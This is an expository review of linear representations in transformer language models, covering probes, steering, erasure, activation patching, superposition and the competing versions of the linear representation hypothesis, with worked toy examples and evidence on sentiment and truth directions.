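# Linear representations in language models, and the structure that a set of directions can miss

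## How a language model's internal vectors are read and changed

A linear representation encodes a property of the input as a direction in a neural network's internal vectors. The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the word vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector close to that of "Paris". Researchers have since reported directions inside large language models for sentiment, truth and the refusal of harmful requests.

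Directions can also be used to monitor models for misuse and deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers adapted a diagnostic technique, reading a property from a model's internal vectors, for this purpose. The monitors need little extra computation because the model has already computed the vectors.

### From tokens to next-token scores

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what they compute. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a row in a learned table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and serves as the starting value at the token's position.

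Every layer then changes the vector by addition. An attention block computes a weighted mixture of information from the current position and earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A feed-forward block takes the vector at one position alone, passes it through a small nonlinear network and adds the output. If $x^{l-1}$ is the vector before layer $l$, the update is

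$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}_{\text{here and earlier}}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it and writes by adding its output back. What it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The Llama-based model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions.

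After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model uses the final position because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole input. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector, so the logits are linear readings of an internal vector. This makes it less surprising that linear readings also work at earlier layers.

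Some recent designs modify the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the stream to several vectors per position, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces the running total with a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with weights the model computes for each token. The GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models in the experiments described below use the plain sum.

### Activations, features and directions

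An activation is the vector at one token position and one layer. A direction is a vector in the same space, considered for where it points rather than how long it is. The individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything, so researchers have to search for meaningful directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour.

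A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a model is claimed to represent, such as the sentiment of a review. Ferrando and colleagues report that the term has no agreed definition, but that people usually mean a property a human can understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worry that this excludes properties nobody understands yet, so they prefer to count as a feature any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ and the activation is a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. They add that whether a representation is linear depends on which properties one counts as features.

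A small case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and a researcher wanted to read off whether a film review is positive. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds an optional constant. Let the weights be $w = (2, 1, -2)$ and the constant $b = 1$, and let one review produce the activation $h = (1, 3, 4)$. The score is

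$$w\cdot h + b = (2)(1) + (1)(3) + (-2)(4) + 1 = -2.$$

A negative score means the probe classifies the review as negative. Logistic regression, the usual form of probe, converts a score $s$ into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Here, the probability that the review is positive is about 0.12.

Adding half of $w$ to the activation gives $h' = (2, 3.5, 3)$. Its score is $4 + 3.5 - 6 + 1 = 2.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.92. The score rises by 4.5 because adding $\alpha w$ always raises it by $\alpha$ times the squared length of $w$, which is 9.

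Other changes to $h$ don't affect the score. Adding five times $(1, 0, 1)$ moves $h$ a long way, to $(6, 3, 9)$, but the score is still −2 because $(1, 0, 1)$ is at a right angle to $w$. A probe reduces the whole activation to one number, so it can't detect changes at right angles to $w$. Those changes span two dimensions in a three-dimensional space and 4,095 in a 4,096-dimensional stream.

### Where a direction comes from

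The weights above were not arbitrary. Suppose two positive reviews gave the activations $(3, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 2, 1)$, and two negative ones gave $(0, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 4)$. The positive mean is $(2, 1.5, 1)$, the negative mean is $(0, 0.5, 3)$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $(2, 1, -2)$. This is the difference-of-means method:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{q \in D_-} a(q),$$

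where $D_+$ and $D_-$ are inputs with and without the feature and $a(\cdot)$ is the activation each one produces. (The constant $b = 1$ puts the dividing line halfway between the two means.) If the inputs come in matched pairs, the same vector is also the average of the differences within pairs, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

The other common method is to train the probe. An optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the researcher takes $w$ as the direction. Training can give less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group. A difference of means ignores this variation, so the two methods can give different directions.

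Different methods of fitting a sentiment direction nearly agree. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote short film reviews from a template, with either two positive or two negative words in the slots, and used five methods to fit a direction to the activations at the adjective. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions from logistic regression and the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.991, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The least similar pair among the five had a similarity of 0.726, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues took the five as noisy approximations of a single direction. That seems fair for the first two, but a little too strong for the least similar pair, which are more than 40 degrees apart.

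The four toy activations do not lie in one plane, so some set of weights and a constant will separate them under any labels, even labels from a coin toss. The same goes for up to 4,097 activations in a 4,096-dimensional stream. Perfect accuracy on the examples used to fit a direction is therefore very weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Researchers instead report accuracy on held-out examples, which they did not use for fitting.

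How informative a test on held-out examples is depends on how the data were split. If versions of the same sentence appear in both the fitting and test sets, a probe can score well by matching topics. Tigges and colleagues ran their later tests with adjectives they had not used in fitting, and they fitted no direction on verbs.

Even when a probe's accuracy is measured cleanly on held-out data, it needs a baseline for comparison. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a linear probe on a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, with 1,000 games split 60/20/20. The probe labelled squares in unseen games as black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.745. A linear classifier with no access to the model, given only where the players had put their discs, reached 0.768, so the activations offered no advantage over the move list for this labelling.

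### Changing an activation

A probe reads an activation without changing the model. Its accuracy shows that the activation and the label are correlated, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the model uses the information to make predictions. To test whether it does, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activation while the model runs, letting the later layers compute with the changed version, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

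Steering is the simplest intervention. The researcher picks a direction $u$ and a strength $\alpha$ and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha u$, as in the toy example. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the opening of an enthusiastic film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction at the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. Tigges and colleagues were still wary of the method because a large enough addition produces activations unlike any the model computes from real text.

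Erasing a direction removes it instead. The formula is

$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - \frac{u\cdot h}{u\cdot u}\,u,$$

which subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ and keeps the rest. With $u = w = (2, 1, -2)$, the toy activation $(1, 3, 4)$ becomes roughly $(1.67, 3.33, 3.33)$, and its score is 1, the bare constant. Every other activation gets the same score after erasure, so the probe can no longer tell reviews apart. When Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction during a test on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. For a model that began at 90% on a two-way choice, a loss of that size would mean falling to about 60%. Nearly half of the effect came from erasing the direction at commas alone, which suggests that the model gathers up the sentiment of a clause at the punctuation that follows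 it.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that activation carried information about the landmark. The prompts share a language, grammar and type of question, so none of those can explain the change. Setting the activation to zero would be a less specific test, because it would remove everything stored there.

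Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an output that needs two components together. Restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks it. A researcher who ran only the first test would wrongly dismiss both components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and the way the prompt is corrupted could also change the conclusions.

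Patching can also change an activation along only one direction. For example, the toy activation $(1, 3, 4)$ has a score of −2, and the positive review $(3, 1, 1)$ has a score of 6. Moving the first along $w$ until its score is also 6 gives about $(2.78, 3.89, 2.22)$, without changing anything at right angles to $w$. Tigges and colleagues did this with real activations in Pythia-1.4b, swapping the sentiment component between positive and negative texts and counting how often the model's answer flipped.

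| How the direction was found | Flipped, template reviews | Flipped, Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic-regression probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Trained to change the output | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Directions fitted for reading sentiment also have a causal effect on the model's answers, far above chance. On phrases written by people, however, they flip the answer about a third as often as a direction optimised to flip it. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the best one for changing it, even for a feature as straightforward as sentiment.

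### More features than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly represents far more features than that. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small artificial networks, one of which fitted five features into two dimensions as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference stays low in high-dimensional spaces, where random directions are usually close to right angles. In 512 dimensions, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.035, which is within about two degrees of a right angle.

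Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find such directions without choosing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect the inputs on which each direction is active and try to name the feature.

Together, these tools suggest a picture of an activation as a list of directions, each with a strength. Such a list can leave out a lot, even for sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of the same event in several tones and for several audiences, then subtracted one activation from the other in each pair. When averaged within each family of tones or audiences, the differences closely matched the shared sentiment direction in Llama, Mistral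 and Gemma models (median cosine 0.953 to 0.975). But removing that direction from a single pair's difference left 83 to 91% of its length.

Some of that remainder surely comes from wording, since the two texts in a pair use different words. But part of it varied systematically with tone and audience on events not used in the fitting. Adding the tone components to Llama's activations changed the tone of its output while almost always preserving the sentiment.

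Even if each feature can be read with its own direction, the whole set of directions may not adequately describe what the model represents. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, object that adding more directions would still produce a "bag of linear directions", with no record of how they are related. For an Othello board, the bag holds 192 directions, one for each of three states of each of 64 squares, and nothing in it shows that "D3 is empty" and "D3 is mine" are about the same square.

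## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims about how models represent features as directions. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not count against another.

### From word offsets to a general claim

In the word vectors of 2013, the step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman":

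$$\text{emb}(\text{queen}) - \text{emb}(\text{king}) \approx \text{emb}(\text{woman}) - \text{emb}(\text{man}),$$

where emb(·) is a word's vector. If every such pair gave the same difference, that difference would be a gender vector, and adding it to any masculine noun would give the feminine one. Researchers test this with questions of the form "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", which they answer with the same arithmetic that leads from "Madrid" to "Paris". GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% on common tests of this kind but fell below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Even in this early work, the answer depended on which words and relations the test contained.

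The arithmetic is also imprecise in newer models. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed "king" − "man" + "woman" with a transformer's token embeddings and found "queen" among the 40 nearest tokens, after excluding tokens that contained "king", "woman" or "women". Guha counts this in favour of the hypothesis, but it is weak support because a word merely related to both "king" and "woman" could rank that high without any constant gender offset.

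In their 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues claimed that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted two new papers that used the name "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools.

The 2022 wording doesn't specify how many features the hypothesis covers. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a strong reading, that every feature a network uses is represented as a direction, from a weak reading, that some of them are.

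The strong reading is false if a network uses even one feature that it does not store along a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues list several candidates, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak reading claims only that some features are stored along directions, so one good example confirms it and no counterexample can refute it. This makes it very safe but not very informative. Smith called it well supported in 2024, and later described the supported part as little more than the claim that at least one thing is represented linearly.

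The strong reading can also be impossible to refute without a definition of "feature". Smith meant a direction with a specific function in the model, so that the model's whole computation would consist of operations on such directions. He thought this unlikely, partly for a reason he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess network that only makes legal knight moves might store the rule explicitly and look it up, but it might instead have a collection of circuits that together produce legal moves, with no activation that represents the rule. In that case, a search for directions would miss something the network can do. This example shows only that the strong reading could be wrong, but Smith wrote in a later review that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong".

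Smith also pointed out that people often add a second assumption, that each direction has one meaning a human can understand. The two assumptions are independent. A network could compute entirely with directions and still use many of them for internal bookkeeping, like a loop counter in a program, which corresponds to nothing in the input.

### Three meanings of "is a direction"

Even for one feature in one model, "the model represents gender as a direction" is ambiguous. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three notions:

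- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", all point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe on the model's vector for a text gives the probability that the next word is feminine.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector changes the gender of the next word without changing anything else about it.

Whether these go together is not obvious. To find out, Park and colleagues started from the softmax at the model's last step. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final vector for a context $x$, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the column of the unembedding matrix for the word $y$. Then

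$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big).$$

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can change in the output while the rest stays fixed. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both at once.

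The subspace notion now becomes exact. Gender has a direction $\bar\gamma_G$ if $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ and all other such differences are positive multiples of $\bar\gamma_G$. The measurement notion follows in one line, because the softmax's normalising sum cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma_G .$$

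The direction is the same for every word pair, and only the positive number $\alpha$ varies. So this shared direction is already a linear probe, and it has one advantage over a trained probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe could pick up that correlation, but the direction from word pairs would not.

Intervening requires a different vector. Adding $v$ to $\lambda(x)$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $\alpha\, v\cdot\bar\gamma_G$, so $v$ must have a positive dot product with the gender direction. To keep the language unchanged, $v$ must also have a dot product of zero with the French direction, and the same holds for every other separable concept.

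A model with two dimensions and four words shows the difference. Let the unembedding vectors be $(0,0)$ for "king", $(1,0)$ for "queen", $(1,1)$ for "roi" and $(2,1)$ for "reine". The gender direction is $(1,0)$ in both languages, and the French direction is $(1,1)$ for both genders. Adding the gender direction to a context raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by 1, which makes French more likely. Adding $(1,-1)$ still raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The direction that changes gender without changing language is therefore 45 degrees from the best direction for reading gender.

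Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call a causal inner product. It replaces the ordinary dot product $u\cdot v$ with $u^\top M v$, where the matrix $M$ makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that $M$ then turns each concept's reading direction into its steering vector, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space. To estimate $M$, they assume that knowing the language of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals nothing about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. This leads them to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. For the four words above, that recipe gives

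$$M = 4\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sends the gender direction $(1,0)$ to $4(1,-1)$ and the French direction $(1,1)$ to $4(0,1)$. These are the right steering vectors, up to length. In a real model, the assumption leaves *d* numbers in $M$ undetermined. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing them, and they take the simplest option.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Most were grammatical or semantic relations from BATS, and four were pairs of languages. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs only, then measured how well that pair's difference aligned with it. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences aligned much better than those between random words. The direction from French to Spanish also separated random passages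 of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not.

To test intervention, they gave the model contexts such as "Long live the" and added the gender vector at increasing strength. At a strength of 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word, and by 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five. In the wider test, the same vector left the odds of "King" against "king" roughly constant, so it did not change capitalisation. Most pairs of separable concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the new inner product, but most random directions in a space this large are nearly orthogonal too.

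All of this applies only to the final layer. The derivation requires the log-odds of two words to be a linear function of the activation, which is true only for $\lambda(x)$, the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix. At layer 15 of a 32-layer model, many nonlinear blocks lie between the activation and the scores, so the cancellation proves nothing about directions there. Park and colleagues state this limit, but many papers on middle layers cite the result anyway.

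Lee, Canby and colleagues note that, in experiments, probes and steering tend to work best in middle layers, where the theory doesn't apply, and they list this mismatch as an open problem. In one study of refusal, sycophancy and hallucination in a 28-layer model, the best layer was the 15th.

### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why a model would end up with parallel differences. They replaced language with a simplified process in which a list of yes-or-no concepts determines each word. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. Each combination of concepts has its own word, so the next word settles all the concepts.

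Their first argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose a trained model gives the same odds of the female word to the male word in all these contexts, for every pair of words. Then $\lambda\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$ equals $\lambda\cdot(\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man}))$ for every such context vector $\lambda$. The two differences are therefore identical except for a component orthogonal to all these context vectors. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real text rarely satisfies it. For example, a sentence about a nurse and one about a general give different odds. Jiang and colleagues accept that the condition is too strict.

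The second argument uses contexts that do settle gender, such as one where the next word must be feminine and the model should give "king" a probability near zero. A softmax probability can approach zero only if the gap between the scores for "queen" and "king" keeps growing, so training keeps pushing the difference $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ further in the direction that separates feminine contexts from masculine ones. If the context vectors stay fixed, this is an ordinary classification problem, and earlier work showed that gradient descent on it converges to the direction with the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the word pair, so the differences for all pairs turn towards it.

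In simulations, linear structure appeared even when Jiang and colleagues generated the dependencies among concepts at random. However, the second argument simplifies heavily by isolating one part of the training problem, holding the context vectors fixed and using an exponential loss in place of the full objective. It also starts from the softmax, so it too explains directions only in the final layer.

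Whether a relation is represented linearly also seems to depend on the training data. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on relations between a subject and an object. In GPT-J and OLMo, a linear map could predict the object from the subject if the two often appeared together in the training data, as countries and their capitals do. It usually could not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found the same contrast between these two relations in models that had learned both well, so a model can learn a relation without storing it linearly.

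### Storing a feature and reading it back

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", meaning that a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, show that this does not follow. They define the two properties separately. Let $z_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in a text and $h$ the activation. Then

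$$\text{linear representation: } h = \sum_i z_i a_i, \qquad \text{linear accessibility: } |b_i\cdot h - z_i| < \varepsilon .$$

The first property is the weighted sum from Elhage and colleagues' definition, where $a_i$ is the vector that feature $i$ contributes. The second is that a probe vector $b_i$ recovers the strength of feature $i$ to within an error $\varepsilon$, regardless of which other features are active.

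A model can represent a feature linearly even when no linear probe can read it accurately. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose they contribute $a_1 = (1,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1)$ and $a_3 = (1,1)$, and only one is active at a time, with a strength between −1 and 1. The activation then lies on one of three lines, so a nonlinear probe can tell exactly which feature is active and how strongly. A linear probe can't, because $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$ forces its response to the third feature to equal the sum of its responses to the first two. A probe for the third feature should respond with 1 to $a_3$ and 0 to $a_1$ and $a_2$, but at least one of those responses must be off by a third or more.

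Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a model needs to store $m$ features when up to $k$ are active at once:

| How the features are read | Dimensions needed, up to constants |
|---|---|
| By any method | $k\log(m/k)$ are enough |
| By linear probes | $k^2\log m$ are enough, and at least $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ are necessary |

The first row comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals with few active components from a small number of measurements, and the second is the new result. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions required in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second. Both still allow a lot of superposition, because for a fixed $k$ the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Adding a constant and a nonlinear activation function to the probe does not help much.

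The proof that $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough is fairly simple. If the feature vectors have length 1 and every pair has a dot product smaller than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together distort a reading by less than $\varepsilon$. Randomly chosen vectors meet this condition once there are enough dimensions.

The number of dimensions needed can be very large, though. For a million features, with ten active at once and an error of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives more than half a million dimensions, far more than any residual stream described here has. But that many dimensions would guarantee accuracy for every possible combination of ten features. In a 4,096-dimensional stream with random feature directions, the other nine features in a typical combination would shift a reading by only about 0.05. A model that can tolerate occasional misreadings could therefore store many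 more features than the formula allows, so the bounds are more useful for showing how the required number of dimensions grows than for estimating how many features a given model holds.

In this analysis, accurate reading requires feature $i$'s probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to what the other features contribute. The features' contributions need not be orthogonal to each other. In the king-and-queen model, for example, the steering vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ are 135 degrees apart, but the reading directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ recover both strengths perfectly. An activation with a gender strength of 2 and a French strength of 3 is $2(1,-1) + 3(0,1) = (2,1)$, and the two readings give 2 and 3.

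Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each feature's probe vector is almost at a right angle to the vector the feature contributes, while the contributions of different features all point nearly the same way. To do this, they add one large shared vector to every contribution and another to every probe. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, the two vectors for a feature must nearly coincide. Whether a real model is close to this second case is an empirical question. In sentiment experiments by Tigges and colleagues, directions fitted for reading flipped far fewer answers than one optimised for changing them, which suggests some distance from it.

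### What survives a change of coordinates

A more basic reason a probe and an added vector can differ is that they change differently when we rewrite the model in other coordinates. Suppose we replace every activation $h$ with $h' = Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and adjust the next computation to match. In the final layer, this means multiplying every unembedding vector by the inverse transpose of $A$. The model's outputs stay the same.

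*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out how each kind of direction changes when the coordinates change from $h$ to $Ah$. Adding a vector $v$ to $h$ gives $A(h + v) = Ah + Av$, so the vector to add in the new coordinates is $v' = Av$. A probe $w$ must give the same reading as before, so $w'\cdot Ah = w\cdot h$ for every $h$. This requires $w' = A^{-\top}w$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$.

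For example, let $v$ and $w$ both be $(1,1)$, and let $A$ stretch the first coordinate by a factor of 3:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v' = Av = (3,\,1), \qquad w' = A^{-\top}w = (\tfrac13,\,1).$$

The activation $h = (2,1)$, which had a reading of $2 + 1 = 3$, is now $(6,1)$, and its reading is still $\tfrac13\cdot 6 + 1 = 3$. Adding $v'$ also still raises the reading by $w'\cdot v' = 2$. But $w'$ and $v'$ are 53 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, whereas $w$ and $v$ were identical.

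A well-chosen change of coordinates can also make the steering and reading directions the same. In the king-and-queen model, multiplying the context vectors by $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ turns the gender steering vector into $(1,0)$ and the French one into $(0,1)$. The reading directions, which change by the inverse transpose, also become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The causal inner product achieves this, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the resulting coordinates.

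Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what counts as the same representation. Some properties stay the same under every invertible change of coordinates, such as whether a set of points lies on a line or how many dimensions a set of directions spans. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles and cosine similarities. Uniform scaling still changes lengths, and so the strength of a steering vector.

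Which changes to a model's vectors matter depends on where in the model they are made. An attention block compares vectors called queries with vectors called keys by taking their dot products. Multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarity between two keys. That similarity is therefore not a fact about what the block computes.

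A difference of means is the kind of vector one adds, because the mean of $Ah$ is $A$ times the mean of $h$. A trained probe's weights are the other kind. Code stores both as lists of *d* numbers, so researchers routinely compare them by cosine similarity or add probe weights to activations. Yao and colleagues don't call this wrong, but want researchers to state which geometry they are assuming.

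Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since training gives it one particular set of coordinates. But they hold that anyone who wants to draw a broader conclusion from those angles must show that they stay the same across training runs, which researchers rarely do. This demand seems reasonable for claims about angles between concepts, but it matters less for someone who only wants a working monitor for one deployed model.

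### A claim that an experiment can refute

Lee, Canby and colleagues want every claim about a linear representation to name a model, a location in it (usually a layer), a feature and a dataset. The feature needs a careful definition because two papers can use the same word for different things. Park and colleagues defined gender through pairs such as "king" and "queen", while a study of Claude 3 Sonnet examined gender bias in sentences, including one about asking a nurse a question. A direction that represents gender in one of these senses may not represent it in the other. It also matters how the labels divide up a feature. In Othello, for example, "mine" and "yours" are much easier to read linearly than "black" and "white".

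They also separate two questions that the literature often conflates. Representation formation concerns the path from the input to the activation. Linear probes test whether the activation at a given layer contains the feature in a form they can read. By their definition, it does if some weights and constants predict the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. Representation use concerns the path from the activation to the output. Interventions test whether changing the feature in the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

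Some researchers have tried statistical tests instead, such as checking whether embeddings fit labels like age or occupation better than they fit shuffled labels. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that such a test can reject the idea that the embeddings are random, but cannot establish that their structure is linear.

Applied to the gender of nouns, the different versions lead to quite different tests:

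| Version | What it claims about gender | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Gender has a direction, like every other feature the model uses | Any feature the model uses without a direction, even if gender has one |
| Weak | Some features have directions, perhaps including gender | Nothing: gender could fail while another feature succeeds |
| Subspace | "King" to "queen" and "man" to "woman" are parallel steps | New pairs align with the gender direction no better than random words do |
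| Formation | A linear probe at a named layer predicts gender | The best probe's error on the named dataset exceeds the tolerance |
| Intervention, one test of use | Adding a vector favours "queen" over "king" and leaves the language alone | The odds of "queen" don't rise, or the odds of "roi" over "king" change too |
| Linear representation | Switching gender adds the same vector in every text | Switching gender alone moves the activation differently for monarchs and for nurses |
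| Linear accessibility | One probe recovers the strength of gender whatever else is active | Other active features push its reading outside the tolerance |

Researchers have to test the narrow versions of the hypothesis separately for each layer and model, because a result for LLaMA-2's final layer implies nothing about its middle layers or about a newer model. But an experiment could at least contradict these versions.

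The claim in the linear representation row can also be made to fit any data by adding features. Suppose that switching gender moves the activation differently for monarchs and for nurses. A defender could add a new feature, "female monarch", with its own direction, and the sum would fit again. In the extreme case, which Smith mentions for sparse autoencoders, there is one direction for every example in the data, and the sum fits perfectly without explaining anything. A good fit is therefore evidence for the hypothesis only if researchers settle on the list of features before they test the fit.

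## The evidence for directions: truth, refusal and the Othello board

The strongest evidence for linear representations comes from interventions and from directions that still work on data unlike the data used to find them. Researchers have run such tests for the truth of a statement, the refusal of harmful requests, factual relations and the squares of an Othello board.

### Truth

A probe for truth can easily detect something that is only correlated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that an earlier truth probe failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark tried to avoid this problem in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) by using sets of very simple statements. Each set used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". They added negated versions of some sets and ran LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters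 on all the statements.

The most obvious alternative is that the direction tracks how probable a sentence is rather than whether it is true. In the 70B model, truth and log probability had a correlation of 0.85 for the sentences about cities and 0.95 for a set of Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'"). The correlations were negative for the negated versions of these sets, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false.

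Suppose a model represents each statement with two coordinates. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is 1 if the city it names is in the country it names and −1 if not. "Paris is in France" is then $(1,1)$ and "Paris is in Japan" is $(-1,-1)$, so the difference of means, true minus false, is $(2,2)$. Among the negated statements, "Paris is not in Japan" is $(1,-1)$ and "Paris is not in France" is $(-1,1)$, so the difference is $(2,-2)$. The two directions are at right angles, and a probe fitted on the plain statements gives both negated ones a score of 0. Pooling all four statements gives $(2,0)$, which lies along the truth coordinate alone.

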